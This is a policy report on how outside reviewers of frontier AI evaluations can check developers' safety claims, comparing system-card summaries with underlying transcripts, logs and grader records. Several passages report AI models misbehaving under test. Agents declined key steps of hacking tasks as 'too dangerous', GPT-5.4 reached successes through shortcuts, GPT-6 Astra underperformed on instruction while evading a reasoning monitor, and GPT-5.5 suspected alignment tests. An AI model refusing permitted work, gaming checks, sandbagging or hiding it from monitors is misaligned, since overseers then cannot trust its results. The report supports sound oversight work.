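# Access Rights for Reviewers of AI Evaluation Data: Summary Reports and Underlying Evidence

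## What evaluation evidence is and who reviews it

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that train the most capable models (the developers) run evaluations before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They then publish a system card, a document that reports the tests and the safety conclusions the company drew from them. Even a long system card is a summary of the underlying evidence, which consists of prompts, logs, scoring code, internal reports, and transcripts (full records of single test runs).

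Outside organisations, such as government institutes, regulators, auditors and independent research groups, also check developers' safety claims. This report calls them "reviewing bodies". Most of what they know about a developer's own tests comes from the developer, so how well they can check a claim depends largely on which records the developer lets them see.

*Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of an accountability report by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, covers what evaluators need to see. Commenters told the agency that lack of access to the components of AI systems was one of the chief barriers to accountability. NTIA thought evaluators would need at least documentation, data, code and models, and sometimes an account of how the company makes its decisions. The list does not name test transcripts, perhaps because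 many tests at the time still put a question to a chatbot and graded the answer. NTIA saw a role for government in arranging access but left the necessary levels of access to later work.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download and alter. The testing of the model is unusually easy to follow because OpenAI published a paper and a model card about it, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an account of its review of the method.

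Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, objects that this covers only the released version, since an attacker can fine-tune the model (train it further) to remove the refusals. OpenAI therefore began by asking whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. High is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. The record from this step is a threat model, which describes the attacker and how much computing power and expertise they have. OpenAI's threat model excludes better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the result for others to build on. A reader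 who sees only the conclusion can easily miss that limit.

Next the developer picks the tasks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so METR thought the results on the fourth, a set of questions about laboratory protocols called ProtocolQA, were especially important. This step produces the test items, their answers and sometimes the reasons for choosing them. METR had to ask for the reasons.

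The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the best a model can do. For gpt-oss, this was the fine-tuning itself. OpenAI first tried it on another model, o4-mini, and later strengthened it on METR's advice with protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. In most evaluations, elicitation means trying out prompts, tools and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using a handful of tasks to explore with, 70 to 80 per cent to tune on, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score alone. The evaluator should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why.

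Much of this is left out before publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that system cards often omit details of method. Yet test settings can change a result substantially. OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the top of that range, and OpenAI advises reporting such a score as a lower bound.

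In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 40 hacking challenges ten times each, producing 400 runs of up to 2.5 million tokens each. They filtered out empty and incomplete logs before analysing the rest. This is routine, but anyone who receives only the filtered set cannot tell how many runs were removed or why they stopped. The International Network wants evaluators to tag every log with its purpose, so that debugging runs and final tests cannot be mistaken for each other.

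Each evaluation run produces a transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into inputs (the instructions and tools the agent starts with), execution (its reasoning, its actions and their results) and outputs (the final answer and the grading). A pass-or-fail score keeps almost none of this. When Dubois and colleagues saw unexpectedly low scores, they read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had given up halfway. This would have looked like a lack of skill from the scores alone. A search for words like "sorry" caught only a few of these refusals.

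A grader, which may be code or another language model, turns the transcript into a score. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision too, because graders make errors. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to fix it and rerun all the models. People who read the transcript can also overturn a score even when the grader applied its rules correctly. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete, at a set level of reliability, tasks that take a person that long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers rejected successes that the model had reached by exploiting shortcuts.

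The International Network's guide covers nearly every record described so far. It excludes the interpretation of results, which makes up most of what remains.

The developer writes up the results internally. In the gpt-oss case, METR saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper and originally mentioned differences between that draft and the published version in its own write-up. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because it treats pre-release drafts as confidential, so the public cannot learn from METR what changed.

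Then someone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. According to OpenAI's model card, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after fine-tuning. When METR asked what result would have counted as High, OpenAI first described "a holistic process". It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. So by OpenAI's account, a record linking the scores to the decision exists inside the company.

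The model card gives the conclusion and lists which of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI counts nine, while METR counts eight in its table, perhaps because METR considers its request for clear High criteria only partly met. Other model cards summarize outside work much more briefly. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sums up METR's testing in one sentence, saying that the findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment.

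### The ladder of evidence

A reviewer may see only the last of these documents, or nearly all of them. The possibilities sort roughly into six rungs.

1. **The public summary.** The reviewer reads what everyone reads. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, announces that the model is the company's first to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had discussed that judgement before launch and left the details of its testing to the system card.

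2. **The unredacted report.** METR (2025) had this for Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, along with a draft internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) did the same for the report on Claude Opus 4.6. For another Anthropic risk report, of February 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that the public version lacks and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer on this rung can test the argument but mostly takes the numbers on trust.

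3. **A sample that the developer chooses.** In the gpt-oss review OpenAI sent METR transcripts and a description of the fine-tuning data. The transcripts came from o4-mini, the practice model.

4. **A sample that the reviewer chooses.** The records are of the same kind, but the reviewer needs an index of all the runs to choose from. The gain is that a random sample supports an estimate. If sixty randomly drawn transcripts contain no fault, the reviewer can put the fault rate below about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Sixty faultless transcripts of the developer's choosing support no figure at all.

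5. **All the records within an agreed scope.** METR moved towards this in August 2026, when it investigated a security incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, that arose from an OpenAI model evaluation. As METR (2026) recounts, its staff spent two days on OpenAI's premises and returned twice. The last visit came about because METR had noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. It takes a reviewer who knows what ought to be there to notice that kind of gap.

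6. **The ability to rerun the test.** After the same incident METR called for independent investigators to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, The Decoder reports. It also wanted complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

### Access to the model and access to the evidence

To rerun a test, reviewers need both the model and the test records, but they often have only one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes access levels that treat the two separately. Reviewers with access to the model can question it and, at deeper levels, fine-tune it or examine its internal workings, while those with access to the evidence can see the records of the developer's own tests.

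METR evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 with no company involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. With access to the model, METR could learn a good deal about its abilities, but it could not see DeepSeek's internal testing. A cooperative developer may not offer much more. Charnock and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results with METR.

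In the gpt-oss review, by contrast, METR judged the evidence and did not repeat the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that fine-tuning experiments on this scale need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have. This seems fair. When a test is very expensive, a reviewer may well learn more from reading the developer's work closely than from running a weak imitation of it. Model access would not have filled the gap METR complained about, because testing gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can now download, cannot reveal which score OpenAI had decided would count as High.

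Access to the model lets a reviewer run new tests on it, while access to the developer's records lets a reviewer check whether the developer's conclusion follows from the tests it ran. If an outside evaluator's score differs from the developer's, the cause could be the prompts, the budget, the grader or a different version of the model, and it is hard to tell which without both sets of records. The UK AI Security Institute asked for both kinds of access in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year. It wanted a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the developer's internal results so that it could calibrate its own.

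OpenAI's May 2026 guidance gives a fair picture of current practice, at least at one company. Its glossary defines an evaluation as a particular test and an assessment as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to state whether a test supports the claim that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold, or that it outperforms another model. It says their reports should describe the exact system, including the harness (the prompts, tools and control software around the model), and the budget. The reports should also explain how the evaluators checked for refusals, shortcuts, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

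These are good standards, and a reviewer could reasonably hold a developer's own system card to them. But OpenAI addresses them to third parties, and it qualifies the list of details with "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI says it makes reasoning traces (the model's written intermediate reasoning) available where evaluators need them, and that METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, have used them since GPT-5. Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 shows their value. The model answered correctly even when high scores might have blocked its deployment, which was reassuring, but in 52 per cent of those samples the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. As OpenAI describes it, this access seems to cover only the evaluators' own tests, and OpenAI does not offer them logs of its own tests in the guidance.

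### The kinds of reviewing body

Government institutes test models themselves, often before release. The UK has the AI Security Institute and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both countries belong to the ten-member International Network. These institutes can draw on national security expertise that private groups lack. They also know transcripts well. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the center uses AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests. But developers mostly take part voluntarily, so an institute can usually request records but not require them. The UK institute thought the science was too new for its tests to certify a model as safe.

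A regulator can demand what its statute allows, and a developer that refuses risks a penalty. They may still disagree about what the developer must provide. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. The Code is more specific about time, setting a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations.

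Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard, and in finance they routinely read confidential records to do so. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. They wrote that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist as of December 2025, though they count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to meet the lowest of their proposed assurance levels. They favour private auditors under public supervision because most governments struggle to build and keep the expertise. Until a law backs their demands, AI auditors can demand only what their contracts provide.

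Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo are in much the same position, but their profession is less established. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications to the company for approval. The company offers to pay them regardless of what they find. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the better terms it got from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR had access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and the companies could not veto the final industry-wide report. They could still redact their own information, and METR concedes that it set a relatively high bar for contesting those redactions because it needed good working relationships with them. Each company could also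 have withdrawn for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

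## What a summary leaves out and when that changes the conclusion

A system card can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. The developer has to leave out most of the record, and usually this does no harm. The omission matters when the missing part would have moved the result across a capability threshold.

### How a true summary misleads

Developers make some of the most important choices, such as which risks to test for, before there are any results to report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, tabulated the dangerous-capability tests that eight developers disclosed for their leading 2025 models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed any test of whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on biological weapons but not on chemical ones. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether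 Llama 4 could help with such weapons but didn't describe their methods or scope.

Readers can find gaps like these by comparing the cards, but a test that the developer ran and then dropped, or part of a test that it skipped, is much harder to notice. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had left out two tasks from a set on AI research because of security concerns about internet access. Without that note, a reader would have assumed the remaining five tasks were the whole set.

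Weak elicitation is hard to spot because it produces the same low scores as a weak model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a task in which the model designs RNA sequences. The basic version gives the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The extended version gives it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the extended version. Anthropic compares the model with human participants only on the basic version, which is fair because the humans saw no earlier attempts. But someone trying to misuse the model would not have to stop after two hours, and the basic score alone would have understated what the model can do.

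Refusals can look like inability in the scores, as Dubois and colleagues found, and so can crashed runs that the developer counts as failures. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the model's performance in red-teaming (attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model) and some automated biology tests, so it took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training. That version also occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions. Refusals can distort comparisons too. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss refused 3 to 4 per cent of the questions in two biology tests. Without this note, gpt-oss would have looked slightly less capable than it is, and any model compared with it slightly more dangerous.

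Graders reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic warns that its automatic scoring may reject some workable designs and pass others that would never produce a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test. Errors can also affect a whole run. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and on 22 September it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Readers of the first version had no way to notice the error. HealthBench doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but the same thing could happen with a test that does. Invalid successes, such as the shortcuts that led METR to halve its estimate for GPT-5.4, make a model look more capable than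 it is.

A summary can also leave out how noisy the scores are. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful, which seems right, since virologists average 0.221 on the test. But if a developer had set a threshold of 0.57, the update would have changed which of the two models exceeded it.

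The last gap is between an evaluation score and the judgement about risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, so an outsider can hardly check whether a result crosses them. These scores cover only the written policies, and the companies' practice may be better.

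Some developers judge a model's risk by comparing it with other models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer concludes that the model's contribution to biological-weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning that it adds little to what people can already get from models they can download. This may well be correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on which model is chosen for comparison, and the baseline rises whenever open models improve. Stelling and colleagues had a similar worry about companies that measure risk against their competitors, because standards could slip everywhere at once. To its credit, Beam's developer warns that higher accuracy on a multiple-choice chemistry test does not demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

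### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer decides to treat a model as dangerous if it succeeds at a set of hacking tasks at least 25 per cent of the time. The model succeeds in 40 of 200 attempts. The system card reports a success rate of 20 per cent, and the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold.

A reviewer then reads the transcripts. In 30 runs the test environment broke before the model could do anything useful, and in another 20 the model refused. None of these 50 runs was a success, so taking them out leaves 40 successes in 150 attempts, or 26.7 per cent, which is over the threshold. The reviewer also finds that 8 of the successes are invalid, because the model came across the answer in a file left in the environment by mistake. That leaves 32 successes in 150 attempts, or 21.3 per cent, which is back below the threshold.

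The developer's conclusion still holds, even though the number behind it was wrong in two ways. A reviewer who stopped after the first correction would have accused the developer of missing a dangerous model, which is a good reason to look for errors in both directions before saying anything.

The result also depends on what the reviewer does with the 20 refusals.

| Way of counting | Successes / attempts | Rate | Against 25% |
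|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 40 / 200 | 20.0% | Below |
| Without broken runs and refusals | 40 / 150 | 26.7% | Above |
| The same, with invalid successes as failures | 32 / 150 | 21.3% | Below |
| The same, with refusals back in as failures | 32 / 170 | 18.8% | Below |
| The same, with refusals as successes | 52 / 170 | 30.6% | Above |

An evaluation should count refusals as failures when the claim is about the product as people will use it. If the developer says that ordinary users will rarely get help with these tasks, a refusal supports that claim. The evaluation should exclude refusals when the claim is about what the model is able to do, such as whether it reaches a capability threshold, because a determined user may get around them, for instance by fine-tuning the model.

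Excluding the refusals, though, assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the rest, and models may refuse precisely the tasks that matter most. It is more cautious to count refusals as successes and treat the result as an upper bound. In the example, this puts the model over the threshold, so the reviewer can't tell from the counts alone whether the model would cross it, and should ask the developer to rerun those 20 attempts on a version that doesn't refuse. If a model tries, fails and then says it would rather not continue, that attempt is a failure, and someone has to read the transcript to tell it from a refusal.

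The reviewer should check what caused each broken run. A run that ended because the evaluator's server crashed provides no evidence about the model, but if the model brought the environment down by deleting a file it needed, it failed the task. The reviewer should also check when the developer decided which runs to exclude, since it is easy to find reasons to exclude runs after seeing the scores.

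The corrected figure is also uncertain. If the attempts are independent, 32 successes in 150 are consistent with a true rate of about 15 to 29 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The range is wider if the developer ran a few tasks many times each. The published 40 out of 200 has a range of about 15 to 26 per cent, which also includes the threshold. A reader of the system card could have calculated this without the transcripts if the card gave the number of attempts.

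### STREAM and the model reports of spring 2025

A reporting standard can address that proviso. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest.

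For full marks on one criterion, a developer must state which scores would indicate that the dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before or after the test. Another requires a sample question and answer, with the sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. All the information must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

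*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion separately, and then all three discussed the scores and settled disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalizing them. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic ones, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

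For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly on at least one test. For eight of those 16, some report met it fully. But no report came close to meeting all 16 on any one test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best result was 11 of 23 for the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report. No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. These included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

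The missing details sometimes changed how the result looked. OpenAI had given o3 an easier form of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent, so o3 looked no better. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison slightly favours Gemini because the experts had answered the harder version of the virology test.

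Three reports are a small sample, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write the standard they applied, and they say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. Other companies were publishing less or nothing, so these were among the better reports of their time.

### The same virology test in September 2026

Reporting has improved since. OpenAI's entry on the virology test in the GPT-6 Astra card states the number of questions (322), who wrote and reviewed them, and the scoring rule. This time OpenAI used SecureBio's preferred format, in which a response earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. The card also gives the human baseline, an average of 22.1 per cent among 36 virologists SecureBio had recruited. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31 per cent, its estimate of what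 an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78 per cent.

OpenAI then counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound of 63.11 per cent. The gap between the two scores is about 24 of the 322 questions. OpenAI explains that Astra refused more often than earlier models in some tests, so this method made some scores jump even though, in OpenAI's view, the model's abilities had changed much less. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores could mistake better safety training for greater danger.

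On this test both figures are well above the threshold. The raw score is almost 25 points above it, and the margin of error is about five and a half points if each question counts as one independent trial. On ProtocolQA, Astra fell short of the threshold of 54 per cent however refusals are counted, scoring 41.36 per cent, or 45.37 with refusals as successes. From the higher score, it would have needed nine or ten more correct answers out of 108, which better elicitation might have produced. Crossing the threshold would have made little difference, though, because Astra was above the threshold on the other three tests in the group and OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology and chemistry.

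Some of the old gaps remain. The virology entry has no sample question, and its text doesn't give a margin of error or the number of runs. OpenAI's only general statement on elicitation is that it tried a variety of methods, including prompting and scaffolding (extra software around the model), "where relevant". OpenAI also doesn't explain how the four tests combine. Three results above the threshold were enough for High, but a reader can't tell whether two would have been.

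Anthropic ran the same test on Mythos 5.1 and reported a score of 0.58. It does give a 95 per cent confidence interval, but it refers readers to earlier system cards for a detailed description of the test, which would lower its score under STREAM. Anthropic calls a result notable if the model matches the experts' average of 22.1 per cent, while OpenAI uses a threshold of 31 per cent. Both models easily exceed both thresholds, but a model that scored 27 per cent would meet only Anthropic's. As in 2025, each company publishes something useful that the other leaves out.

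### What fuller records showed in medicine

McCaslin and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx as a warning. By their account, its maker, Merck, deliberately obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market. A company's publications can give the wrong impression even when it hides nothing so serious. In two well-studied cases in medicine, reviewers obtained material beyond the published articles and could compare the articles with it.

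Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, looked at twelve antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies had registered 74 trials of these drugs with the FDA, covering 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51 per cent) positive, and the companies published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 appeared as not positive. The journals therefore contained 51 of the trials, 48 of which (94 per cent) appeared positive.

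This inflated the apparent benefit of the drugs by 32 per cent overall, and by between 11 and 69 per cent for individual drugs. All twelve still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data. The fuller record would not have changed the conclusion that the drugs work, but it could easily have changed the decision of a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects, or comparing a drug with psychotherapy.

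The second case took much longer and concerned oseltamivir, an influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu and that many governments stockpiled against a pandemic. An early review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, accepted that the drug reduced complications, based on a pooled analysis of ten company trials. Most of those trials had never been published in full. In 2009 the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed this out, and the Cochrane reviewers found they couldn't verify the claim. They asked Roche for the data and obtained the full clinical study reports by 2013, after a long public campaign.

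Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors for Preventing and Treating Influenza in Healthy Adults and Children*, based the new review on such reports, covering 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. They found that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and increased nausea and vomiting, but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. The reports also showed, as a journal article normally would not, that the evidence on pneumonia was weak, because much of it came from patients' own accounts and the trials had not confirmed the diagnosis consistently.

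The fuller record helped clarify what the two sides disagreed about, but it didn't end the argument. *Oseltamivir Treatment for Influenza in Adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) analysed individual patient data from Roche's trials and did find fewer hospital admissions among patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. A foundation with a grant from Roche paid for the work. Jefferson and colleagues had counted everyone in the trials, infected or not, on the grounds that doctors usually prescribe the drug without a test.

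The comparison with AI fails in several places. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the companies had registered the trials and their planned outcomes with the FDA in advance. No such register exists for AI evaluations, so a reviewer who receives a thousand transcripts may not know how many other tests the developer ran.

The incentives also differ from those in drug trials. An AI developer that hopes to find no dangerous capability can get that result by not trying very hard, without hiding anything, whereas a drug company can't get the effect it wants that way. Records of elicitation are therefore more important in AI than anything comparable in Turner's data.

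Drug trials and AI evaluations also differ in timing. It took about four years to get the Tamiflu reports, but the drug had not changed by then, whereas a frontier model may be out of date in a few months. But an outsider with access to the model can rerun a test in days, while rerunning a trial with thousands of patients is expensive. A drug trial also measures roughly what people care about, whether patients get better. A virology quiz is only a distant proxy for a biological attack, and reading more transcripts won't change that.

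Only a fairly modest lesson carries over. An interested party's summaries can favor one side even when each is accurate, and this bias can be large enough to affect some decisions but not others.

### The case for better summaries

Developers can fairly reply that this calls for a better summary rather than access to their files. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to add little to the work of running a rigorous test. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A published summary is also available to every expert, whereas a confidential review involves only a handful, who are short of time. The UK AI Security Institute did not complete its agentic tests of how well people can monitor Astra, and it noted that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

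Two of the findings above support this view. Reed and colleagues found the problem with o3's virology scores and the missing baselines for Gemini using only public documents. In biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High anyway, so a reviewer would probably gain little from reading transcripts to check whether the model really scored 56 per cent.

Transcripts can also fail to show that a model underperformed on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Because the model was following instructions, this is not evidence that it underperforms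 on its own initiative. But a reviewer with every transcript would face the same problem, perhaps with weaker tools.

This is a strong case for good summaries but a weaker one against access to the records, partly because good summaries are still rare. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that every evaluation report should state, among other things, who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine such points, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports did reasonably well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They did badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15), which a reader would most want to know before trusting the rest.

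More recent figures are no better, though they cover a different field. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published scores and flags what is missing from them. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities. Of these results, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the token limit. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold in about half of the groups. Different settings probably explain much of this, but readers can't confirm that when the settings are missing.

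Even if developers adopted STREAM in full, a complete summary could still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers the information to see the flaws. In the invented example, the developer could have reported the number of attempts, the prompts, the grader and the margin of error, and scored very well against the standard. The total would still have included the 8 invalid successes, because nobody had read the transcripts and a developer can't report errors it hasn't noticed.

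Under STREAM, a developer may leave out details that would help an attacker, such as parts of its elicitation method, if it shows them to an independent party who confirms this in the model report. This is sensible, but it only works if someone outside the company can see the records and knows what to look for.

Finally, the hardest judgements often rest on evidence that STREAM doesn't cover. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons is the point at which a model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's marks for notable capability on both automated tests relevant to CB-2, and in the RNA task it did better than three quarters of the 57 human participants. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because experts who worked with it found that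 it had few original ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes misrepresented findings in the literature.

Anthropic describes these weaknesses at length and acknowledges its doubts. The experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version and says this modestly reduces its confidence. The experts also differed in their views. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. In a separate exercise on a crop disease, general biologists and specialists both made plans using the model, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart.

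A reader could take all this as support for Anthropic's conclusion or as a sign that the model is closer to the threshold than Anthropic thinks. More of the detail STREAM covers wouldn't help much, because the standard applies to benchmarks and not to red-teaming. A reviewer would need to read the red-teaming sessions and find out whether the chemist who gave the model a 0 had asked it similar questions to the two who were impressed.

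## Which risks call most for underlying evidence

A reviewing body can't read every record a developer keeps, and no developer will open all of them. It makes sense to ask for the most underlying evidence on the risks where a wrong summary would be hardest to notice and do the most damage. Four tests help identify those risks.

The need for underlying evidence depends partly on how much judgement lies between the data and the conclusion. Anyone with the model and a set of questions can check a developer's claim that the model answers 56 per cent of them correctly. But to conclude that the model could not replace a leading virologist, somebody had to weigh conflicting expert opinions, and the scores don't show how they did it.

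Another factor is how much the developer must withhold from the public. Even the best public summary has to leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor, so nobody outside the company will see those details unless the developer shares them in confidence.

It also matters whether the model may behave differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Where it is common, even a complete and honest account of the tests may be a poor guide to what the model does in real use.

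The last test is how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. The other tests indicate how easily an error could go unnoticed, but not whether it would matter. A developer that wrongly judges a model dangerous keeps a useful tool from biologists, but one that wrongly judges it safe may contribute to many deaths.

The law already singles out similar risks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists the risks that large developers must assess. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. SB 53 adds serious crimes that AI systems commit autonomously, and the Code adds harmful manipulation. Neither list includes automated AI research, although SB 53 has a separate provision on developers' internal use of their models.

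Applied to four of these risks, the tests give roughly this order:

| Risk | Judgement needed | Must be withheld | May differ when tested | Cost of wrongly concluding "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Very high | High | Very high | Very high |
| Automated AI research and internal use | High | Very high | Medium | High |
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | High | Medium | Very high |
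| Cyberattack | Medium | High, for a time | Medium | High |

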